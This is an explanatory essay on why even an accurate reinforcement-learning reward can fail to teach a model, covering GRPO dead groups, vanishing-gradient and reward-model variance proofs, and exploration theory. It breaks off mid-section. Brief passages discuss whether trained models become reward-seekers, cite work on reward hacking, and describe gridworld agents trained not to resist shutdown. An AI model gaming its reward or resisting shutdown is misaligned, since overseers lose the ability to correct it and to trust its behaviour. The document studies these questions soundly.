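# When an alignment training signal is not enough to teach competence

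## What it means for a training signal to teach

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems serve people's interests, often express that aim as such a score. Even when the score captures the aim exactly, the program can learn almost nothing from it.

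In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a simulated human build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the simulated human could see the plan of the house. Both received the same reward, +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one, so they shared a goal by design. After training with a standard algorithm, the assistant built 0.0% of the house on average, and the simulated human had to do about as much work as when it built alone.

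### Policies, rollouts and updates

A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to each action the learner might take next, and in current systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy. The learner receives numerical *rewards* during the attempt, and the *return* is their sum, though many methods count later rewards slightly less. For a language model, the actions are words or pieces of words, a rollout is a whole answer, and the reward often arrives as a single number at the end.

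Most of the methods that matter here are *policy-gradient* methods. They run the policy several times, score the rollouts, and adjust the weights slightly so that the actions in high-scoring rollouts become more probable and the actions in low-scoring ones less probable. The policy learns only from its own attempts, without examples of what it should have done instead.

A rollout's *advantage* is how much better it scored than the average of its comparison group. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes GRPO, a popular method for language models that samples a group of answers to the same question, often about eight, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's spread. Suppose two of the eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25, so before the division each right answer has an advantage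 of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update favours the right ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are right, which is why Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this kind of training blind at both ends of the success rate.

Learning therefore depends on *reward variance*, the amount by which the reward differs between the rollouts that the current policy is likely to produce. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all the answers in a group of eight rollouts will be wrong about 92% of the time, leaving no variance in the reward. At one success in five tries, that falls to about 17%.

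Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and usually then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, as part of post-training, so it starts with a model that has already learned from earlier training.

### Stating a goal and changing a learner

A reward has two uses that are easy to confuse. Designers use it to specify what they want, for example by assigning +1 to one outcome and −10 to another. The training algorithm uses it to update the policy slightly after each batch of rollouts.

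In some settings, an accurate reward function is enough to find the best policy. If a program has a complete model of its world, it can compute that policy from the reward function using a method called value iteration. This method passes the value of a distant, high-reward state back to the neighbouring states, then to their neighbours, until the value of every state takes the distant reward into account. The program doesn't have to reach the high-reward state first. A policy-gradient learner has no such access to the reward function. It gets a number only for what it actually did, so a reward it never reaches can't affect what it learns.

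Turner (2022) took this much further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. He suggested replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater". If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops a piece of trash into a bin, then on his account each press strengthens the computations that were steering the robot at that moment, such as recognising trash, moving towards it and grabbing it. The robot need not end up with a desire for button presses. He argued that a reward is a schedule of reinforcement and should be judged by the cognition it builds, rather than read as a measure of how good it is for trash to be in bins.

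A reward that teaches well may be a poor description of what anyone wants. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs gives it a treat when its front paws briefly leave the floor. The trainer does not want that movement for its own sake, but rewards it because the dog can progress from it to standing. Presumably the reverse is also true, and a reward that accurately describes what someone wants may teach poorly.

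Turner's essay drew some sharp replies on the forum. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, argued that gradient descent selects for policies that get a lot of reward, and that a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded should tend to beat a policy of only trying to finish the task. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, would have softened the claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on related questions, suspected that much of the difference was terminological, since people can expect the same things to happen in training whether or not they call the reward an "objective". Turner mostly kept to his position, and said that some of the people who told him the point was obvious had gone on to make the mistake themselves.

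Much of that dispute is about what a trained system ends up caring about, which this section doesn't need to settle. It is largely agreed that in policy-gradient training, a reward affects the learner only through the updates it causes. If that is right, even a perfectly worded goal teaches nothing unless it causes useful updates.

### Task rewards and alignment signals

A *task reward* is given for completing the task, such as when a program passes its tests, the answer to a maths problem matches the key, or a game character picks up the coin. An *alignment signal* is a reward, a penalty or a loss (a measure of error that training reduces) meant to express how the system should behave or whose goals it should serve, beyond finishing the task.

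Li and Shi give a clear example in agents that make phone calls on a customer's behalf. Such an agent should not call outside business hours or keep calling someone who does not answer. Breaking these rules does not stop the agent from settling a billing dispute, and often helps. A reward for settled disputes therefore cannot express the rules, so training needs a separate penalty for breaking them.

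Most training signals mix alignment with ordinary task performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model then trains against those scores. Murphy gives summarising text and writing poetry as typical uses, and both are ordinary tasks. But a rater may also prefer an answer because it is honest, or because it declines to help with something dangerous, and the comparison records only which answer the rater preferred. The Minecraft reward is also mixed, because counting blocks measures a task, but the blocks are those of a house that only the human knows about. When a learner gains skill under a mixed signal, there is usually no way to tell how much of the gain came from the alignment part.

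### Four ways for a correct signal to fail

A signal is *flat* when everything the learner is likely to do earns the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, records a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt. A signal can also be flat at a nonzero score, even an accurate one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model tends to produce.

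A signal is *too noisy* when it varies mostly for reasons that have little to do with what the learner did. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the idle Minecraft assistant this way. Its reward also depended on the human's actions, and a sensible guess about a hidden plan sometimes lost it a point. Noise is in one respect a milder problem than flatness, because averaging over more rollouts takes more compute but will bring out a faint pattern in a noisy signal, which it can't do for a constant one.

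Some training signals are easiest to maximize by doing nothing, so successful training produces a useless policy, called a *do-nothing solution*. When Li and Shi trained agents on penalties alone, with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so under a pure penalty a skilled, well-behaved agent can only tie with it. The Minecraft assistant reached a similar result for a different reason. Its reward did favour better policies (another assistant from the same paper built 27% of the house), but early in training the clearest pattern in the noisy signal was that touching blocks loses points. Do-nothing solutions also tend to be hard to escape, because once the policy stops acting, every rollout earns the same zero and the signal gives it nothing to learn from.

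The last kind of signal *does not depend on competence*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues on agents that should not resist being switched off. The agents play in gridworlds, simple games on a board of squares, where they collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. One of the two measures, Neutrality, is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length of game. An agent could achieve this by pressing the button at random half the time and never picking up a coin, which takes only enough skill to reach the button. Cullen and colleagues score coin collecting separately, as Usefulness, and their agents came close to the best possible score on both. Because Neutrality does not count coins, it would not by itself push an agent towards collecting them, or towards idleness as a bare penalty does.

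### Alone, but starting from where?

A signal *bootstraps* a learner if it alone takes the learner from near-zero competence to useful competence. Whether a signal can do this depends a great deal on what the learner starts with. A network with random weights starts with no skill, while a pretrained language model may already have most of the skill that the reward appears to teach.

In a small demonstration of this, Murphy took a pretrained and fine-tuned language model and trained it for 20 steps on a guessing game. The model had to find a secret number between 1 and 10 in at most four turns, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. The average reward rose from 0.8 to 1.0, and the text the model wrote per turn shrank from about 900 tokens (word pieces) to about 500. The reward made the model terser and more reliable, but the number of turns hardly changed from around three, because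 the model already used binary search, the best strategy for the game, before the first update. A network with random weights, trained the same way, would have produced gibberish and received the penalty for an unreadable move almost every time, so its rewards would have hardly varied and given it little to learn from.

The same question applies to a much more famous result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. During training it began to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its own work. Murphy reports that many researchers dispute the early impression that the reward had created a new ability from nothing. The general view, he writes, is that the underlying model had already seen such reasoning in its pretraining data, and that reinforcement learning brought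 it out and amplified it. In one experiment he cites, the same kind of training did not produce these patterns in a model whose pretraining lacked them. This is fairly good evidence that the reward did not create the ability by itself, though it is weak evidence about what a much longer run might have done.

Turner once argued that learners were unlikely to become reward-seekers, partly because a learner early in training would have no notion of reward for the updates to strengthen. He withdrew the argument in a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Language models already know what reward is from pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward along with everything else.

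Pretraining helps only as far as it supplies *coverage*, the probability that the starting policy gives to good behaviour. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a puzzle about a graph, a network of points with ten paths of ten points each leading out from a centre. The language model started with no right answers and still had none after training with any of the four methods, including two designed to give credit for intermediate steps. A smaller puzzle had three paths of three points, and the model could solve it about 20% of the time before this training. All four methods taught the model to solve that version. Because the puzzle changed and the model did not, the comparison doesn't show how much a better model would have helped with the large version. It does show that a pretrained model can learn as little as one with no pretraining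 when the task is far enough from what it already does.

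## Proofs that a correct signal can have almost no gradient

A policy that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward for success, and one that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts learns, but perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. Much of that slowness comes from how policy-gradient training uses the reward, and a policy with a single weight is simple enough to show this exactly.

### A policy with one weight

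Suppose the policy's only weight is θ, and it succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0 the policy succeeds half the time, and at θ = −9.2 it succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the expected reward is p. The signal is correct because the expected reward rises exactly when the policy becomes more likely to succeed.

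Training follows the *gradient*, the rate at which the expected reward rises as θ rises. For the logistic function, the gradient is

p(1 − p).

The gradient here is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, the gradient also equals the variance of the reward.

The small gradient slows learning twice over. Under *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, θ moves at a rate of p(1 − p). But p itself barely responds to θ when p is small, because each unit of movement in θ changes p by only p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the speed at which the success rate grows:

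dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Integrating this from a starting rate p₀ gives the time needed to reach a success rate of one half:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀).

The wait is about 13 units of time from p₀ = 0.1 and about 10,000 from p₀ = 0.0001. The units depend on the learning rate, so only the ratio matters. For small p₀ the first term is much larger than the others, so making success ten times rarer makes the wait about ten times longer.

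Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same gradient for a small problem with two situations and two actions. They compared it with supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the right action instead of scoring whatever the learner tries. Supervised learning raises the logarithm of p, and its gradient is 1 − p, which is largest when the policy is at its worst. Solving the one-weight case for both methods gives these times to reach a 50% success rate:

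| Starting success rate | Learning from reward | Learning from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Schaul and colleagues explain that the reward case has an extra factor of p because the learner generates its own training data. An incompetent policy produces few examples of competent behavior, and the update weights each action by how often the policy takes it.

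### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Nobody has the exact gradient of a large language model's expected reward. GRPO estimates it from the advantages within a group of answers. In symbols, answer i gets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, this comes to zero divided by zero, which standard implementations, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, treat as zero.

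If a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that G answers are all correct or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G (Koyluoglu, 2026, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*). With eight answers per group, about 83% of groups contain both correct and wrong answers at p = 0.2, but only 0.8% do at p = 0.001. The policy can learn only from these mixed groups, so at p = 0.001 a trainer has to generate about 125 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get one.

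Dividing by s gives a rare success more weight. A lone right answer among eight gets an advantage of about +2.5, while each right answer gets only about +0.9 when four of the eight are right. But the division does not make a success more likely to be sampled, and when p is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly 8p, so the average update still shrinks in proportion to p.

These dead groups are common in practice. Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer each of 37,970 maths problems eight times before any reinforcement learning on them. On 51.4% of the problems, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong.

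One remedy is to avoid such problems. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until its batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this step raised its score on a maths competition from 42 to 50, but it was the last of several cumulative changes, so its separate contribution is hard to know. Koyluoglu's method instead predicts which problems will give mixed groups before generating any answers, and in his comparison DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Both methods move effort towards problems that already have some reward variance, and as Koyluoglu points out, no way of choosing problems can create a gradient where p = 0. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also proves that, on hard problems, filtering strengthens the push away from wrong answers much more than the pull towards right ones.

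Another remedy is to create a gradient for groups in which every answer is wrong. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes two ways to do this. "Replay" replaces one of the wrong answers with a verified correct answer to the same question. "Virtual reward" compares the wrong answers with a fixed baseline of 0.1 instead of the group's average, so each one gets a negative advantage. Replay adds information, but it requires already having a correct answer. Virtual reward adds very little information, because lowering the probability of eight wrong answers raises the probability of all the others, and on a hard problem almost all of those are also wrong.

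### The same result for language models

The general result comes from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that for any single prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to its weights. The proof relies on *softmax*, the function that language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities. With softmax, an answer affects the gradient in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If the likely answers all earn about the same reward, their advantages are close to zero. An excellent but very unlikely answer has a large advantage, but its tiny probability cancels it out.

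The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a model whose answers are all equally mediocre is stuck for the same reason as one whose answers are all equally bad. Razin and colleagues expected this problem in two common situations, when the new task looks very different from the pretraining text and when the trainer wants to reverse something the model already does, as in much of alignment training.

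To rule out poor exploration as the real obstacle, the researchers chose classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient, which takes every label into account even if the model never tries the good ones. They first trained each network to spread its guesses over several labels per example. Then, for some of the examples, they rewarded only a label that had not been among them. Reinforcement learning still could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning did so quickly. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² under reinforcement learning, where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, and no faster than ln(1/σ) under supervised learning, which is the same gap as in the table above.

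They also looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the model's reward was low and hardly varied. On one of these, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 made the result worse, and so did two standard ways of making the model's answers more varied. A short phase of supervised training beforehand raised the final reward to 0.54.

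It makes sense that higher learning rates failed, because they enlarge the update for the whole batch, and the prompts with flat rewards still contribute almost nothing to its direction. The experiments used Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales gradients automatically but has the same limitation.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In 2025, Razin and colleagues (a different group of co-authors) applied this result to reward models. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its *accuracy*. Given a prompt and a way of choosing pairs of answers, accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the *ground truth reward*, an assumed score for what people really want. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are:

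Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r])²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where E stands for the average and y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the current policy.

A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still produce almost no reward variance. Suppose the model being trained has three likely answers, each with a probability of about a third, and an excellent fourth answer that it gives once in a million tries. If the reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 1, and that order is correct, its accuracy is perfect, but the reward variance is only about one millionth.

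Their main theorem gives a minimum for how long training takes. To raise the expected reward on a prompt by any fixed amount, gradient flow needs a time of at least

constant × (average initial reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers, the network's sensitivity to its weights and the strength of any penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. A small starting gradient would not be enough to prove it, because a gradient can start small and grow quickly. They showed that with low variance the higher derivatives are small too, which rules this out.

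The bound is a lower limit on training time, and actual training can take much longer. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower limit rises only tenfold. In the one-weight example, training time is proportional to 1/variance, so the same fall makes training take about 1,000 times as long.

Their second theorem is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise much faster. The slow one works like the example above. The fast one scores a single good answer far above the rest and ranks almost all other pairs the wrong way round. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. Even with the fast one, the time needed grows with the inverse of the good answer's starting probability, so the policy must already produce that answer occasionally.

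A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Take two good answers, A and B, and two reward models that each reward only one of them. A policy that already gives answer A fairly often learns quickly from the model that rewards A and arbitrarily slowly from the one that rewards B. The reverse is true for a policy that favours B. This holds even if both policies start with the same expected true reward, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model.

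A small gradient doesn't matter when a reward model only selects among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, because it only has to rank the answers correctly.

They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They used a separate reward model in place of human preferences so that they could measure the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements, using different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The five trained models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers, with reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11.

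The squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them flattened on purpose, and Razin and colleagues warn that the correlation with accuracy would not be negative for every set of models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect model than with direct training on the true reward, and sometimes fell.

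A further experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several language models of up to 3 billion parameters. The most helpful reward model differed between language models. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every language model and the largest gains in its own score. But the true reward did not rise as much, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

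### What the proofs assume

All the theorems assume softmax policies, which language models use, and exact gradients. Real training has to estimate gradients from samples, which adds noise, so the second assumption mostly makes learning easier than it is in practice. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if two reward functions differ only on answers the starting policy hardly ever gives, training on either one produces nearly the same policy for a long time, even with exact gradients. Early in training, a reward function that correctly gives credit for a rare good behaviour therefore has almost the same effect as one that gives it none.

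The theorems on accuracy and on the choice of reward model make the stronger assumption that the policy is *tabular*, meaning it has a separate adjustable score for every possible answer. In a real network the answers share weights, so learning one changes the others. This could speed up learning if the good answers resemble common ones, but it could also slow it down. In the small problem that Schaul and colleagues studied, two situations shared one weight, and improving in one often made the policy worse in the other. The policy then had to learn the neglected situation from an even lower success rate, where the gradient was even smaller. With eight situations, the policy tended to learn them one after another, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the last.

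The slowness also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient corrects for how weakly the probabilities respond to the weights. In the one-weight example, it moves θ at a constant speed, and the time to go from p = 0.0001 to one half drops from about 10,000 units to 9.2. For a language model, it would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which Razin and colleagues consider impractical. It also fails if no rollout ever succeeds, because it then has nothing from which to estimate the gradient.

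A simpler idea is to multiply all the rewards by a large number c. This multiplies their variance by c², but a constant reward stays constant, so subtracting the average still leaves zero. If the reward is nearly constant, scaling it amplifies the sampling noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards did not change their results.

GRPO is a partial exception because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so rewards of 0.500 and 0.502 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. In principle, this makes a reward model usable even if it separates the likely answers correctly by only tiny amounts, although it also magnifies errors of the same size. The main experiments with Pythia used a method without this division, so the squeezed reward model might have done better under GRPO. The division doesn't help when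 the gradient is flat because success is rare, since most groups then have no differences to magnify.

### Adding a second signal

If rescaling cannot create differences between rollouts, a designer can add another signal that varies where the first one does not. Let O be the reward for the outcome, F the added signal and b its weight. Li and Shi start from the standard formula for the variance of a sum within a group of rollouts:

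Var(O + bF) = Var(O) + b² Var(F) + 2b Cov(O, F).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if rollouts with a high O also tend to have a high F, and negative if they tend to have a low F. When every rollout fails, O is constant, so the first and last terms are zero and only b² Var(F) remains. An added signal can therefore get learning started only if the failed rollouts differ in F.

This condition is easy to check before training. In Li and Shi's software repair test, F was the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passed. Early attempts passed none of them, so F was as flat as O, even though it looks like a sensible way to reward partial progress. In theorem proving, failed attempts differed in how many steps of the proof remained, and rewarding that progress removed the dead updates that had taken up about 16 of the first 40 iterations. Penalties for bad actions usually meet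 the condition too, because an untrained policy tends to break a rule in some attempts and not in others. However, their experiments showed that a penalty alone teaches the policy to do nothing.

The covariance term matters when the alignment signal and the task reward conflict. Suppose two rollouts out of eight complete the task for a reward of 1, and both do it by breaking a rule. If the penalty for breaking the rule is also 1, the two successes score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the six failures. Each signal varies across the group, but their sum is constant, so the group provides no learning signal. Changing the size of the penalty changes this result, even though the rule stays the same. With a penalty of 0.5, a quarter of the task reward's variance remains. With a penalty of 2, the update makes the only rollouts that completed the task less likely.

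### A large gradient can point elsewhere

The bounds of Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance makes learning slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse, that under the basic policy-gradient method the expected improvement is at least some multiple of the reward variance. The improvement is in whatever reward the trainer supplies, and raising that reward may not bring the policy closer to what the trainer wants.

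Training can stall even when the reward is entirely correct. Shang and colleagues studied a policy with one rare best answer, one more common mediocre answer and a number of bad ones. In their demonstration, the best answer earned 1, the mediocre answer 0.8 and the others −1. Early in training, the mediocre answer scores well above average, so its probability rises. It rises faster than the best answer's because each answer's update is proportional to its current probability, and the best answer becomes even rarer. Eventually the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so the rewards hardly vary and the gradient nearly vanishes. They proved that the delay in learning the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough. When they changed the mediocre answer's score to −1, making the reward less accurate, the policy moved directly to the best answer.

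Partial credit can cause the same problem. Suppose an answer must satisfy two constraints, and the policy independently meets the easy one half the time and the hard one 1% of the time. A reward of 0.5 for each constraint met has about 13 times the variance of a reward of 1 given only when the answer meets both, but about 96% of that variance comes from the easy constraint.

Shang and colleagues compared these two reward schemes by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as that the response must start with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit, but could learn both when rewarded only for full success. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases with one much easier constraint where the model learned both quickly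 with partial credit, while rewarding only full success failed. Starting success rates are therefore a useful warning sign, but they do not determine which reward will work better.

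## Proofs about the cost of finding the first reward

In a task with many steps, the chance of success is often the product of the chances of getting each step right, and it can be so low that the learner never sees a reward. Theorists have worked out how many attempts the first success takes and which kinds of help reduce that number.

### The combination lock

The standard example is the *combination lock*. The learner makes 20 choices in a row, each between two options. One sequence of choices earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns 0, so a single wrong choice makes the attempt fail. The learner can't tell from the reward which choice was wrong.

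A learner that chooses at random opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average, and each additional step doubles that number. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the example from a 1993 paper by Koenig and Simmons and uses it to prove that a common exploration rule called ε-greedy can need exponentially many attempts. This rule usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. Before the first reward, all the estimates are zero, so it chooses at random every time.

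Now suppose the trainer can start the learner one step from the end, with the first 19 choices already made correctly. A random guess opens the lock half the time, so finding the last choice takes two attempts on average. The trainer then starts the learner two steps from the end. The learner already knows the last choice, so it has only one new choice to find, which again takes about two attempts. Working back through all 20 steps takes about 40 attempts. A real policy-gradient learner would need more, because one success changes its policy only slightly, but the total would still grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

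This method assumes that the trainer can put the learner in any state and knows which states lie on the way to the reward. Restoring a saved state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot. Uchendu and colleagues instead use a second policy, the guide, which acts for the first part of each attempt and then hands over to the learner. As the learner improves, the handover comes earlier. They prove that the number of attempts then grows only polynomially with the number of steps (as a fixed power of it), provided the guide often enough visits the states that the best policy would visit. The guide doesn't have to act well in those states. This helps little in the lock, because the guide can reach the last step with a chance of success only by making 19 correct choices. A mediocre guide is more useful in a task with many routes to the same place.

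Resetting is easy with language models because the state is the text so far. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) give the model most of a known solution and reward it for completing the rest, then reveal less as it improves. If the model gets each of n steps right with probability p, it completes the whole solution with probability pⁿ. If only one step is missing, it succeeds with probability p. They tested this on a 16-step puzzle that random answers solve about once in 65,536 tries. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught a small Llama model only the format of the answer, whereas their method taught it the puzzle in under 700 iterations. The method needs worked solutions, which contain far more information than the reward.

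Controlling the starting state isn't always enough, either. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning can remain infeasible even if the learner can restart from a well-spread set of states, when its set of possible policies isn't guaranteed to include a good one. The proof uses locks whose true state the learner cannot observe directly.

### Keeping track of what has been tried

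Random search needs the million attempts, but a more systematic learner can succeed in fewer without any help from the trainer. If the learner can observe which step it is on and whether it has already made a mistake, the 20-step lock has only 78 combinations of situation and choice. An *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching situations that are new to the learner, can steer each attempt towards a combination it hasn't tried, so the learner will open the lock within 78 attempts.

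*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves a general version for worlds in which actions have uncertain results. The bonus for an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried it in that situation. Over T attempts, the total reward lost compared with the best policy is at most about

H · S · √(A · T),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The average loss per attempt therefore falls towards zero, and nothing in the bound is exponential in H.

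The difficulty is that S, the number of situations, can be very large. If the learner sees only the list of choices it has made so far, the same lock has about a million situations, and counting visits to them is no better than trying every combination. Text has the same problem, because every partial answer is a different situation. A bonus can help there only if the learner can recognise that two situations are alike.

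### How much the starting model has to know

A pretrained model already makes some answers much more likely than others, which can shorten the search. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the data needed to train such a model from the computation needed. Data is measured by the number of answers that a person or a checker has to score, and computation by the number of answers the algorithm draws from the model.

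In their setting, the algorithm can reach the model only through a *sampling oracle*. It submits a prompt and receives a random answer, along with d numbers, called features, that describe the answer. The policies are *linear softmax* policies:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π_ref the starting model and φ the features. Training adjusts only the d weights in θ, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model. The parameter β sets how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to the starting model.

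The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, across all answers, of the best policy's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's. A large C means poor coverage. If the best policy gives some answer half the time and the starting model gives it once in a million tries, C is at least 500,000.

Their lower bound is that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either have at least an eighth of all possible answers scored or draw on the order of C samples, up to limits set by d and β. The proof uses a problem in which only one of a huge number of answers is good. The algorithm can find that answer by sampling from the starting model, which takes about C draws, or by trying other values of θ until one makes the answer likely. Only values that point in almost exactly the right direction do this, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

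The same bound does not apply to data, because the reward depends on only d unknown weights. The algorithm can estimate those weights from the scores of a modest number of varied answers, then predict the scores of other answers without more feedback. But this only lets it recognise a good answer, so it still has to draw samples until it finds one.

Earlier methods needed few scores but had no known efficient implementation. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few scores, and it runs in time polynomial in C. It first draws many pairs of answers from the starting model and requests scores only for pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not cover. The number of pairs it needs scored in this step depends mainly on d, regardless of how many it draws. It then estimates the reward, uses the estimate to filter new samples from the starting model, requests scores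 for some of those, and repeats.

The finished policy still relies on this filtering, so each answer it gives can take about C draws from the starting model. With C at 500,000, the algorithm saves much human labelling but leaves most of the search to be done. Foster and colleagues also prove that, if the best policy has a suitable form, exploring piece by piece instead of one whole answer at a time can replace C with a coefficient for single tokens. In a 20-step lock, that would reduce the factor from about a million to two.

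### Exploring first and asking a person later

When the reward comes from a person, the number of questions the learner asks may matter more than the number of attempts it makes. To reduce the questions needed, Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, divide training into two phases. In the first, the learner explores without a task reward, following an exploration bonus and recording what happens. In the second, it picks some of the recorded situations and asks a person whether a particular action in each was good or bad. It then works out a policy from its records and the answers, without acting in the world again.

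An ordinary learner needs a reward for each step, and a complicated world can require a huge number of steps. A learner that explores first can learn how the world works without anyone watching. A person then only has to explain what counts as good, which may be much simpler than how the world works. For example, the physics of a robot doing a backflip is complicated, but a person can easily judge whether the flip succeeded.

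The learner also uses the records to choose good questions. Each time, it compares all the reward functions that roughly fit the situations it has already selected, and picks the recorded situation where their values differ most. Kong and Yang prove that the number of questions grows roughly as H · D², where H is the number of steps in an attempt and D measures the complexity of the reward function. This number does not depend on how complicated the world is or how close to perfect the final policy must be. PEBBLE, a practical method for learning from human preferences, also starts by exploring without a task reward.

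The proof assumes that the person's answers follow a pattern the learner can represent, and that they are right more often than wrong by a fixed margin (for example, right 80% of the time). The learner still has to explore at least as much as before. Because the first phase has no reward, it also has no penalty for harm, so the learner may try dangerous actions as readily as safe ones. That is acceptable in a simulator but often not elsewhere.

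### When the right answer isn't enough

In the lock, the learner fails because it almost never sees a reward. A learner can also fail even when the trainer supplies the right answer to every example. In the *parity* problem, the input is a row of d bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even.

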